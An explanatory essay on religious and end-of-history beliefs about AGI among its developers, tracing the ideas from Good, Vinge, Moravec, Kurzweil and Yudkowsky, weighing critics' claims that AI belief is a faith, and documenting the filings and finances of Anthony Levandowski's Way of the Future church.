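# Religious and End-of-History Beliefs About AGI Among Its Developers

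## What counts as a religious or end-of-history belief about AI?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of their founders, researchers and admirers describe this work in religious terms such as gods, demons, prophecy, salvation and the end of the world. Many critics now call the whole enterprise a faith or a cult. It is harder to establish how much of the religious talk anyone believes, and in what sense, because people use the same description for very different things.

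Religious language about AI ranges from formal worship to party jokes. Way of the Future is a registered church for what its founders called the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), Avital Balwit reports that people at Bay Area parties like to say AI researchers are "building God". Balwit, who is chief of staff to the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, says nobody she has met means it literally.

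### The basic terms

Some of the disagreement about "AI religion" is a disagreement about what AGI is. Definitions vary by company. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI in terms of labour, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), the critic Nathalie Maréchal describes what the industry is promising as a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings. Hope for such beings is hard to see as anything but religious, while hope for the systems in OpenAI's charter need not look religious at all.

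Superintelligence, the step beyond AGI, is an AI system far more capable than people in almost every field. The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.

Eschatology is a theological term for a doctrine about the final events of history and the fate of humanity. Millenarianism, which most scholars treat as synonymous with millennialism, is belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth. The name comes from the Book of Revelation, in which Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the last judgment. Scholars have since broadened the term considerably. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in a specialist dictionary, includes secular movements, and Jayne Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, concedes that any exact definition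 is partly stipulated.

### Cohn's five marks

The classic test comes from Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval and Reformation sects. Cohn held that millenarians expect a salvation that is collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. The faithful enjoy it as a group, on earth rather than in heaven. It arrives soon and suddenly, it brings perfection and not just improvement, and supernatural agencies cause it or at least help. Salvation in this sense need not involve sin. Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of new religions, explained it for PBS as a condition of permanent well-being.

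A generic AGI prophecy is that within a decade or so somebody will build a machine more intelligent than any person, the machine will design better machines, and disease, poverty and perhaps death will end. The question is whether this counts as a religious or end-of-history belief.

The promised salvation is collective. OpenAI, for example, says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) objects that this salvation is selective, because only an elite will be able to afford to upload their minds or leave the planet. The prophecy would still fit Cohn's category, since his faithful were also a select group, though Thelot's objection may be fair as a complaint about justice. The odder difference from Cohn's faithful is that belief plays no part in the selection, so a sceptic with cancer would get the cure like everyone else.

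The promised future is more or less earthly, since the cures and cheap goods would arrive in this world. The versions in which people leave their bodies and live on as software sound more like heaven, although that software would presumably still run on physical servers.

The word "imminent" partly fits, because some AI developers think the change could come soon. Jeremy Nixon co-founded AGI House, a San Francisco "hacker house" whose earliest gatherings drew many founders and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks machines could match or exceed the traits that make us human within the decade, according to a New York Times article by Cade Metz excerpted in the blog post *Building a machine God* (2026). Forecasters disagree about whether the change would also be sudden. A short forecast is not religious just because it is short, since a person can reach one by extrapolating a trend.

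Whether the change is total depends on the version of the belief. A system that did most paid work would transform the economy without perfecting anything. The utopia in Thelot's account, with abundance for all, settlements on other planets and eternal digital life, is among the most total versions.

The prophecy does not fit the word "miraculous". Balwit says that nobody thinks they are making something supernatural or divine. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks the performance of AI systems, told Metz that people say they want to build a "machine God" and are not joking. Neither of them counted how many people hold these views, and Balwit has an employer whose reputation is at stake. But the two reports conflict less than they seem to, because somebody can be serious about building a machine with godlike powers and still think it will obey the laws of physics. Nixon claims that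 AI will, "practically speaking", achieve what religions say their deities could achieve. This is a claim about what AI will achieve, and it does not imply that anything is supernatural.

Thelot's essay inadvertently shows how hard the gap is to close. She fits the AI story to a six-stage pattern for millenarian stories (a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to human survival, a divine intervention, and a utopia). Her divine intervention is a researcher solving the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. She allows for this by letting a human breakthrough, such as scientists diverting an asteroid, replace divine intervention in secular stories. By that standard, almost anything would be close enough to a miracle to fit the pattern.

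The other way to close the gap is to use a broader definition. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, argues that Cohn's definition is too narrow for the movements scholars find, some of which expect a salvation that is less than total, partly in heaven, or not supernatural. In her definition, a "divine or superhuman agent" brings about the salvation, alone or with humans who follow its plan. The closest precedent for AI is in the encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements*, which describes UFO believers who expect extraterrestrials to help save humanity in accordance with natural laws. A superintelligence is superhuman by definition, so it also seems to qualify as such an agent.

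UFO believers think the aliens already exist, have a plan and are in touch with certain people, whereas believers in AGI have to build their agent first and are following their own plans rather than the agent's. So the generic prophecy is roughly millenarian on Wessinger's definition and has at most four of the five features in Cohn's.

### Catastrophic, progressive and avertive beliefs

Wessinger also coined the terms for the two main types of millennialism. Catastrophic millennialists think humanity is in constant decline, so a superhuman agent must destroy the present world before a better one can begin. Progressive millennialists think humanity is improving and that people can bring about collective salvation by following a divine or superhuman plan.

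Thelot reads the AI story as catastrophic, with mass unemployment and upheaval as a "necessary" precursor to a new Eden. By contrast, a person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone usually isn't looking forward to anything afterwards. That view is apocalypticism in the popular sense given in CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), belief in the likely or impending destruction of the world, but it doesn't include a millennium.

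Nixon is a better example of the progressive type. He told Metz that AI has begun to solve hard mathematical problems, will soon cure diseases in the same way, and represents "something analogous to the Second Coming". Progressive millennialism can be violent, though Wessinger at first assumed it would be peaceful. Contributors to a book she was editing then identified two violent examples: Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which some thirty million people starved, and the Khmer Rouge, under whom about two million died. AI companies are not revolutionary movements with enemies to eliminate, as both of these were, but the examples show that optimism about where history is going does not make people careful about how they get there.

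In *Avertive Apocalypticism*, the folklorist Daniel Wojcik (2011) adds another type of believer, who thinks that a catastrophe is near but that the right action can prevent it. He contrasts these believers with fatalists such as the Dispensationalists, evangelical Christians who consider trying to stop the end hopeless and possibly heretical. Most of his cases involve instructions from a divine or superhuman source. Members of the Aetherius Society, a UFO religion, store prayer in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and discharge it to ward off wars and hurricanes. Wojcik also includes wholly secular cases, such as Jonathan Schell's book on nuclear war and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*.

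Jacob Coxon would fit the category of avertive apocalypticism. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public statement, which Rebecca Solnit (2026) quotes at length in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*. In it, Coxon accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and reports that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The statement is a warning, which makes sense only if somebody can still act on it. Putting it in this category doesn't settle whether it is correct. The category also includes Carson, whose warnings about pesticides had merit.

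The types overlap in practice, as CenSAMM notes, and Wojcik finds all three in the Aetherius Society. A founder who expects AI to end disease, fears that it could end humanity, and concludes that the right company should build it first would be both progressive and avertive.

### Religion by content and religion by function

Whether any of this is religion also depends on how we define religion. We can define it by its content, such as gods, spirits and the supernatural, or by its function, such as giving people meaning, shared ritual and a community.

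Judged by its content, most belief about AI doesn't count as religious because, as with Cohn's last mark, it doesn't involve the supernatural. Even Way of the Future is an unclear case, since it had worship and a Godhead, but the Godhead was to consist of computer hardware and software. It counts if a religion only needs a god, but not if it needs the supernatural.

If religion is defined by its function, far more counts as religious. A review in Christianity Today (2022) of *Work Pray Code*, Carolyn Chen's book about Silicon Valley, describes technology workers who find meaning, belonging and personal transformation at work, with managers, executive coaches and meditation teachers in the role of clergy. Greg Epstein, who trained as secular humanist clergy, argues from similar resemblances in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Wessinger uses a related idea, "ultimate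 concern", meaning whatever matters more to a person than anything else in the universe. In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (2026), Geoff Shullenberger reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who inspired many of today's AI developers and later turned against the project, wrote as a teenager that the pursuit of superintelligence was "the Interim Meaning of Life". This is clearly an ultimate concern, although it involves no god.

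Functional definitions of religion are hard to limit. An essay in Christianity Today (2016) suggests that every grand story about what matters in life is in some sense religious, including political ideologies, economic systems and even secular apocalypses. On that view, belief in AGI certainly qualifies, but so does belief in free trade, so it is not an interesting finding that belief in AGI is religious.

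Balwit's case complicates the functionalist view. She agrees that intense, world-shaping work has long given people meaning, but she also attends churches and synagogues because she feels something is missing. If building AI did for her what a religion does, it is not obvious why she would go to them.

The term "quasi-religious" is useful for things that resemble religion in belief, ritual or organisation but that nobody presents as a religion. Most of the disputed cases fit this description.

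### Four grades of evidence

Since the definitions give different answers, it is often more useful to ask what kind of evidence there is that somebody holds a given belief. There are roughly four grades:

- Figure of speech: a joke, metaphor or analogy, such as "building God". The speaker may believe nothing of the kind.
- Ritual: something people do together, such as the "feel the AGI" chants at OpenAI. Gravestein quotes a 2023 article in The Atlantic in which three employees said that the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. Rituals take more effort than jokes, but sports teams have them too.
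- Stated doctrine: a claim that someone makes in earnest, under their own name, about what AI is or what history is for.
- Organisation: a body with a name, a legal form and a religious purpose on paper.

A strict definition helps avoid an error that Ben Jones (2022), in *Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, finds throughout the scholarship on his subject. Scholars see images of catastrophe in both religious apocalyptic writing and a secular text, and conclude that religion influenced the secular text. This does not follow, because the images could have come from somewhere else. His best example is a 2001 speech in which George W. Bush said that terrorists might burrow deeper into caves. Two scholars heard an allusion to the Book of Revelation, where the wicked hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones thinks Bush was more likely referring to actual caves.

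Jones proposes counting a secular idea as apocalyptic only when its author explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. Nixon's remark about the Second Coming qualifies as such a reference, though it is only an analogy. A prediction that AI may kill everyone is not enough by itself. Jones admits that the rule will miss some real influences, and says that in those cases we cannot know. He also argues for strictness because, following the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, he thinks people use these labels to discredit ideas, since calling an idea apocalyptic suggests that it is irrational. The same caution applies when Maréchal writes of "cult-like beliefs", Shullenberger of a "millenarian" pursuit and Solnit of the worshippers of machines, because all three are writing against the industry, though they may be right.

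A belief can have a high grade of evidence but little influence. An unspoken conviction held by someone who runs an AI company matters more than a registered church with no power over any such company, but it is much harder to document.

The people who run the companies matter most here because of what they might do. Maréchal describes the worry that if AGI will solve all of humanity's problems, building it as fast as possible, with whatever resources it takes, becomes a moral duty. Coxon's statement suggests that some builders keep working while believing that the result could kill everyone. Faith in a coming transformation would explain that, but so would money, rivalry, or the thought that somebody worse will otherwise build it. The main question is therefore whether a leader who expects salvation from AI accepts dangers that someone with the same information and commercial incentives,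 but without the belief, would refuse.

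## Where did religious ideas about AI come from, and does their ancestry discredit them?

Nearly every part of the generic AGI prophecy was in print before any of today's AI companies existed. A few mathematicians, roboticists and science-fiction readers developed it between 1965 and about 2010, sometimes in obscure places such as a NASA symposium and an email list. Critics use this history to argue that belief in AGI is a religion in disguise. The early writings support that argument much more in some places than in others.

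### From Good to Kurzweil

The central argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quotes Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

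Nothing in this argument is religious. Anyone who rejects it has to deny that machines could outdo people at everything, or show that each round of improvement would be harder than the one before. Good's own hopes and fears about the conclusion changed over time. He opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he later suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

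The word "singularity" is slightly older. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan credits von Neumann with the idea that machines would one day improve their own design. But Ulam's sentence does not mention machines improving themselves, and Vinge thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

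Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, added a promise of immortality for individuals. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagined a robot surgeon that reads a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a computer simulation, until the skull is empty and the patient is living in the machine. Anyone who had done this could avoid death by keeping backup copies. Moravec also expected robots to succeed biological humanity, and he welcomed it. He based his timeline on computing power. According to the encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity*, he predicted that supercomputers would have enough of it for human-level AI before 2010.

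Vinge put a date on the singularity. He wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's paper has religious lines. He imagined a universe full of "benevolent gods", admitted that he might like to become one, and ended with Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once we can no longer comprehend it. But he did not promise salvation. He thought that human extinction was possible and might not be the scariest outcome, and that confining a superhuman mind was impractical. He argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted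 rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines, and that competition would also defeat any ban. Even immortality worried him, because a mind that lives for thousands of years must either repeat itself or grow, and if it grows enough it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought a more optimistic version to a much larger audience. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines and no longer have to die. A 2009 documentary about Kurzweil ends with him saying that God does not exist yet.

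### The young Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the singularity a purpose in life. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he describes reading a sentence in a book by Vinge about a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work.

Within months, Yudkowsky, aged seventeen, announced an essay to the mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian group who wanted to live for ever. The announcement, *Sites* (1996), included his Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), in the Observer, had already described the Extropians as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

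Yudkowsky explained his reasoning two weeks later, in a thread that somebody had titled *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). He argued that we do most things for the sake of some further goal, and that the meaning of life, if there is one, would be a goal that justifies itself. He had not found it, so he thought the sensible interim goal was to create minds intelligent enough to find it for us, which he called "Powers". A Power would question all its goals, work out the meaning of life, and then follow it, provided that the meaning could override whatever goals its builders had put in. He concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off". If our lives turned out to have no objective meaning, then ethically speaking he did not care whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms. He ended by asking whether this was now atheist enough.

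Others on the list weren't convinced. Damien Sullivan, posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), answered the remark about spare atoms with "I care." He also pointed out that Yudkowsky assumed a Power that found the meaning of life would be ethical, without knowing what that meaning was. Hara Ra (1996) observed that replacing "Powers" with "God" turns the thread into theology. Mark Crosby's post *A Protestation of Faith* was a mock creed to "the Singularity Allmighty". So insiders were comparing these ideas to religion, partly as a joke, decades before the current critics.

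In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager with no means of building AI, made the argument that comes closest in this history to a religious doctrine that would justify extreme risk. It combined a duty to hurry, trust in the goodness of a higher being, and indifference to human survival if that trust was misplaced.

Yudkowsky then changed his mind, in stages. In 1999 he still wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he insisted that the singularity was a "natural, non-mystical" event and that its supporters were not "sitting in a circle chanting over a computer". He wrote that anyone who identified it with Armageddon should preferably keep quiet about it, and that anyone who wanted Armageddon should call themselves an Armageddonist. One of the principles, Apotheosis, offers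 the prospect of endless growth for every human being. But he also admitted there that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, and that he no longer knew whether being super-ethical would mean being kind to us.

By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky was treating benevolence as something engineers would have to design. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, describes his institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs. He still hopes for paradise, and *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) lists perfect health and immortality among his ambitions for humanity. But he thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would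 kill everyone.

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious in any way. Yudkowsky said no, and that humanity should treat religion as a mistake, say "Oops" and move on.

### Noble and Geraci

David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology has been a religious project for about a thousand years. He thought technology and religion had grown up together, contrary to the common view that one advances as the other retreats. Medieval Christians believed that Adam lost his likeness to God in the Fall, and some came to think the useful arts could help restore it. Noble traced this idea from the monasteries through Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI. Samuel Loncar, quoted in The New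 Atlantis, accepts this history and adds that the faith has now spread through the most influential sector of the economy.

Noble's case is strongest for people who said they were doing God's work, as Bacon and the monks did. It is weaker for AI researchers, most of whom say no such thing. Like Christians, they hope to live forever, but they need not have got that hope from Christianity.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower claim. In "Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article, he compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and a few other writers on robotics with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found several features in both:

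- A divided world. The ancient authors saw a struggle between good and evil. The robotics authors set mind and machine against the body.
- Alienation. The ancient authors felt out of place in a world that the wicked ruled, while Moravec and Kurzweil feel trapped in bodies that think slowly and die.
- A new world. God would establish a heavenly kingdom. In the robotics books, according to a line of Geraci's that Thelot quotes, there will be a "fantastic paradise in which robotics and AI improve mankind and the world".
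- New bodies. The resurrected would have purified bodies, and uploaded people would have machine ones.

For his 2010 book of the same name, Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the virtual world Second Life. But his evidence is mainly a comparison of texts, which is better evidence of resemblance than of descent. As Jones's complaint about presidential caves suggests, two writers can use the same image without either having taken it from the other.

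The resemblance is also uneven. Moravec and Kurzweil fit Geraci's pattern well, but Good's argument has none of its features. Vinge's account includes the new world and the new bodies, but he thought the coming era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which apocalyptic beliefs usually rely on. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that anyone's fate would depend on their convictions, arguing that such a powerful force would affect all humans in the same way.

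The nearest thing to a Last Judgment is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted to Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, in which a future AI tortures for ever everyone who heard of it and failed to help bring it about. Epstein calls this "AI hell", which is fair. But Yudkowsky's response was to delete it and ban discussion of it. (A cynic might point out that churches have banned things too.)

Other writers point to different origins. In *The Anti-Human Religion of Silicon Valley*, Rushkoff traces the hope of leaving the body behind to the Russian cosmists, who told American spiritualists that technology could beat death, and to the gnostic idea that the body is the source of sin. O'Sullivan starts with the RAND Corporation, where Cold War strategists learned to treat intelligence as pure calculation. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), a scholar of Judaism, writes that transhumanism, the movement to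 overcome human limits with technology, gives technology religious significance. Hughes (2012), who runs a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, thinks people began to imagine radically better lives as soon as they could think abstractly.

These accounts can't all be right about the main source, although several could be partly right. If Hughes is correct, religion and transhumanism could resemble each other even if neither descends from the other, because both respond to the same old wish not to suffer and die.

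### Religion in disguise

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) is probably the best statement of the charge that these beliefs are religious. In what he calls "Religion 2.0", believers imagine building something with all of God's attributes, which gives committed atheists the comforts of faith. The AI is omnipotent and omniscient, and it is either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how careful the programmers were. Believers also say that the matter is urgent and that they need money. Cegłowski counts four routes to immortality: medical nanotechnology, brain scanning, resurrection from other people's memories, and, if we already live in a simulation, backups kept by whoever runs it.

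Cegłowski also explains why the resemblance should count for something. Suppose people in funny robes come to your door and tell you a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you examine their arguments, and you may lose the debate because they are cleverer than you. If you take the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and you conclude that they are a cult whatever their arguments are. Cegłowski thinks long chains of abstract reasoning lead very clever people astray especially easily. When nobody can test the steps, it's sensible to give more weight to the outside view.

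Shullenberger's August 2026 essay in the Washington Post relies more on biography, linking today's AI developers to the teenage Yudkowsky. This is reasonable evidence of influence, but weaker evidence of what those developers believe now, because Yudkowsky gave up his early views and many of the developers read him after he had done so.

O'Sullivan, writing in Noema in December 2025, says the early theorists' work "read like medieval theology", brilliant but disconnected from how anyone was building AI, though he grants that it clarified questions of control. His main interest is in how the prophecy benefits the people who make it. If AGI is inevitable and deadly, the public needs responsible people to build it, and those people need enormous investment and little regulation. He notes that forecasters have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last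 century, which is soon enough to justify spending now but too far off for anyone to hold them to account.

O'Sullivan's argument doesn't combine easily with Cegłowski's. O'Sullivan concludes that the goal was always profit and never saving humanity. If so, the companies' leaders are salesmen rather than believers, and the religious language is marketing. A company could contain both kinds of people, but evidence that a chief executive is cynical is evidence against that executive's faith.

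### Does the origin of an idea count against it?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Leo Szilard read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells shortly before he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and such bombs were later built and worked. Cegłowski unintentionally gives another example when he points out that the alchemists were right that matter is made of tiny particles, and that physicists eventually turned base metals into gold, although the gold is radioactive.

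He also begins his talk with the fear that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. The end of the world by fire is a biblical fear, yet he calls this one a legitimate concern. The physicists at Los Alamos calculated the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski would reply that they could trust the calculation because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody understands minds. This is a good reason to rely on the outside view when there is little other evidence, but it becomes weaker as evidence accumulates.

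Thelot commits the fallacy in almost pure form. He writes that the similarities between AI warnings and old prophecies "indicate that the warnings are of less concern in the making of policy". His better evidence is a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed predictions of apocalyptic events. A bad track record is a good reason for doubt, but most of those predictions rested on scripture, so they are a poor guide to predictions that rest on something else. Also, a list of predictions of human extinction can only contain failures, because nobody would survive to record a success.

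Critics make this charge against both optimists and pessimists about AI. Thelot and Cegłowski use it mainly against people who fear superintelligence, while Solnit and Maréchal use it against the people building it. Solnit treats Coxon's resignation statement as an overdue warning, but on Thelot's reasoning it would be an ancient anxiety in a new form. If a resemblance to religion refuted both the hope and the fear, it would follow that AI will neither save us nor destroy us. That is a substantial forecast about technology, and nobody can establish it by comparing texts.

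Looser definitions of religion don't help the critics much. Carolyn Chen told Ivan Natividad of UC Berkeley that workplaces have become the new "faith communities" of Silicon Valley. But this applies as much to a company that sells advertising as to one that builds AGI, so it can't be a reason to doubt forecasts about AGI.

Disliking the people who promote these ideas is no better a guide to whether they are true than knowing the ideas' religious origins. Writing for Christianity Today, whose readers can presumably recognize a rival religion, Moore (2026) makes this point in his title, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*.

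### Checking the forecasts

Believers often keep their faith after a prophecy fails. Levy recalls in *Dreaming of the End of the World* that Leon Festinger based the theory of cognitive dissonance on cases in which the world did not end and many of the disappointed became more fervent. It is easier to hold people to forecasts of AI ability, because these imply intermediate results that can be checked.

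The predicted dates have a mixed record. Good's prediction for the twentieth century was wrong. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about ten trillion calculations a second, and supercomputers passed that figure early in the 2000s, but human-level AI did not arrive then. Vinge said that he would be proved wrong if hardware performance leveled off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stall at about that time, but total computing power kept growing as engineers ran more processors in parallel. He also expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and the period he predicted runs until 2030. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 looked eccentric in 1999 but no longer does.

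O'Sullivan is right that the predicted date has kept moving later, but the predicted wait has also become shorter. Good allowed up to 35 years in 1965, Vinge allowed between 12 and 37 in 1993, and O'Sullivan finds current claims ranging from five to 20. Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't seem to fit a date that always stays the same distance away.

The forecasters have done better at predicting what machines would be able to do. The same encyclopedia entry on the singularity reports that by 2019 many models had passed the human level on tests of image recognition, speech recognition and language understanding. AI systems have since moved on to hard mathematical problems. In 2016 Cegłowski observed that AI was succeeding by pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, and he took this as a reason to doubt the superintelligence story. He was right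 about the method, but it has since produced the most general systems anyone has built. He also compared AI risk to string theory because nobody could do experiments on it. Researchers now have capable systems to experiment on.

AI companies now plan to carry out Good's key step, machines designing better machines. Coxon says that OpenAI and Anthropic are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". It is not yet known whether the improvement will run away as Good expected.

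These successes support only the claims they test. Someone could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about uploading, immortality or the kindness of a superhuman mind. Those are also the beliefs that look most like religion.

### Why weak evidence persuades

Ancestry can't refute a forecast, but it can help explain why people accept one too easily. Levy, a philosopher, thinks people enjoy apocalyptic stories and should therefore discount them to some degree. He suggests looking at the quality of the evidence believers cite and at whether they act on what they say. In a 2012 Ipsos poll, 8% of people named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, as the date of the apocalypse, but few of them seem to have worried much about it. By contrast, climate scientists who predict catastrophe work to high standards of evidence, and some decide not to have children. Levy thinks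 it is probably too soon to judge the experts who predict an AI catastrophe.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the kind of sacrifice Levy has in mind. But it is better evidence that Coxon's beliefs are sincere than that they are true. A few of the Millerites, who expected the world to end in the 1840s, reportedly abandoned their businesses too.

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument is the clearest case of hope taking the place of missing evidence. He wanted the Powers to be good, and his elaborate theory of goals seemed to show that they would be. Sullivan found the flaw within a week. Yudkowsky took several years to see it, and when he did, he changed what he was working on. Hara Ra was right that the discussion had turned into theology, but Yudkowsky couldn't have learned from that remark which step of his argument was wrong.

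## What was the Way of the Future church?

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped start Google's self-driving car project (now the company Waymo), founded Way of the Future to promote the worship of an AI god. It was a tiny religious non-profit in California. Epstein thinks it may have been the most formal attempt to organise a community of belief around an all-powerful AI. Evidence that people in the technology industry literally worship AI should be easiest to find here, but there is very little of it.

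### From the filing to the revival

Levandowski filed the founding papers with the state of California in September 2015, according to Dezeen, while he was still at Google. He did not announce the filing. In 2016 he left to found Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought the same year. Waymo sued in February 2017, alleging that he had taken trade secrets with him, and Uber fired him in May.

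The church became public only that September, when Backchannel, a magazine published by Wired, found the state filings while preparing a profile of Levandowski. Solon (2017) reports in the Guardian article *Deus ex machina* that the church did not reply to questions. Most of what is known about Levandowski's doctrine comes from a three-hour interview he gave Wired in November.

Little happened after that. By June 2019 the word "god" had disappeared from the church's website, according to Mind Matters' *True Believer Loses Faith in Fully Self-Driving Cars* (2019). The church dissolved at the end of 2020. TechCrunch found this in state and federal records, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down*. Epstein dates the closure to February 2021, but the legal dissolution came first. Levandowski gave the church's $175,172 to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights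 organisation, The Independent reported. He said the Black Lives Matter movement had made him want to do something with a more immediate effect, although he still supported the church's mission, according to Futurism's *True Believer*.

In November 2023, Levandowski told a Bloomberg programme that he was bringing the church back and that "a couple thousand people" were already involved. There seems to be no report of anything the revived church has done since, so the revival may have amounted to little more than the interview. A 12 December entry in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) only repeats what he told Bloomberg. InvestMETS's undated profile, *Pronto’s Levandowski*, is about his work as head of Pronto, which automates vehicles for mines and quarries, and mentions the church only as something he founded.

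### Two filings with two mission statements

News reports give two different versions of the church's mission. Both are genuine, because the church described itself to two different authorities.

The 2015 filing with California gives the purpose as "to develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence", and to improve society through understanding and worshipping it. Solon and Live Science's *Church that Worships AI God May Be the Way of the Future* both quote this version and trace it to the state. Documents filed with the federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which Wired quoted in November 2017, give the purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead" made from computer hardware and software. Gizmodo and TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* both trace that version to the IRS.

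Other writers mixed up the California and IRS wordings. A forum post by Deleted member 30996, in *ex google exec is starting his own a i church*, attributes the California wording to the IRS. Axios attributes the IRS wording to the article that first exposed the church, but Wired did not publish that wording until two months later.

The California wording commits the church to helping build its god, which would make it an AI developer of a sort, but the IRS wording could describe a group that waits for somebody else to build one. According to Gizmodo, Levandowski told Wired he was open to the organisation working on AI itself, but there is no sign that it ever did.

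### Was it legally a church?

A religious corporation formed under state law is not automatically a church for federal tax purposes. A religious organisation can be exempt from federal income tax if it operates exclusively for religious or other charitable purposes, does not enrich insiders, does little lobbying and stays out of election campaigns. Churches also have fewer forms to file, and special procedures protect them during audits, as the Congressional Research Service's *What Is a "Church" for Federal Tax Purposes?* (2025) explains.

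Congress has never defined "church" in the tax code. The courts look at what an organisation does and avoid judging the merits of its beliefs, so an AI Godhead would not have been a problem in itself. The IRS's 14 criteria include a creed, ordained ministers, established places of worship and Sunday schools. Some courts also require a church to have at least a body of believers who regularly assemble to worship. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled against an organisation whose "virtual congregation" listened to sermons by broadcast and over the internet, because its members could not associate with each other in worship.

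Way of the Future would have struggled to meet any of these tests, since Futurism reports that it never had a physical location, rituals or gatherings. IRS data collected by Siviq, a website that tracks non-profits, show that it filed a Form 990-PF, the annual return for private foundations, which churches do not have to file. Imperigo's *Nonprofits & Foundations in Walnut Creek, CA* also lists the organisation as a private foundation. The usual description of it as a registered church is therefore only loosely true, because Levandowski registered a religious non-profit and called it a church, but it filed its tax return as a private foundation.

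### Officers, money and members

Most of what we know about the church's finances is public because of that status; a recognised church could have kept them private. Its return for 2015 lists three unpaid officers: Levandowski as "Dean", John Gardner as secretary, and Lior Ron, who co-founded Otto with Levandowski, as treasurer and chief executive. Together they reported eleven hours of work a week, and the organisation reported no money and no charitable activities that year. The return is dated 30 October 2017, about a month after the press discovered the church.

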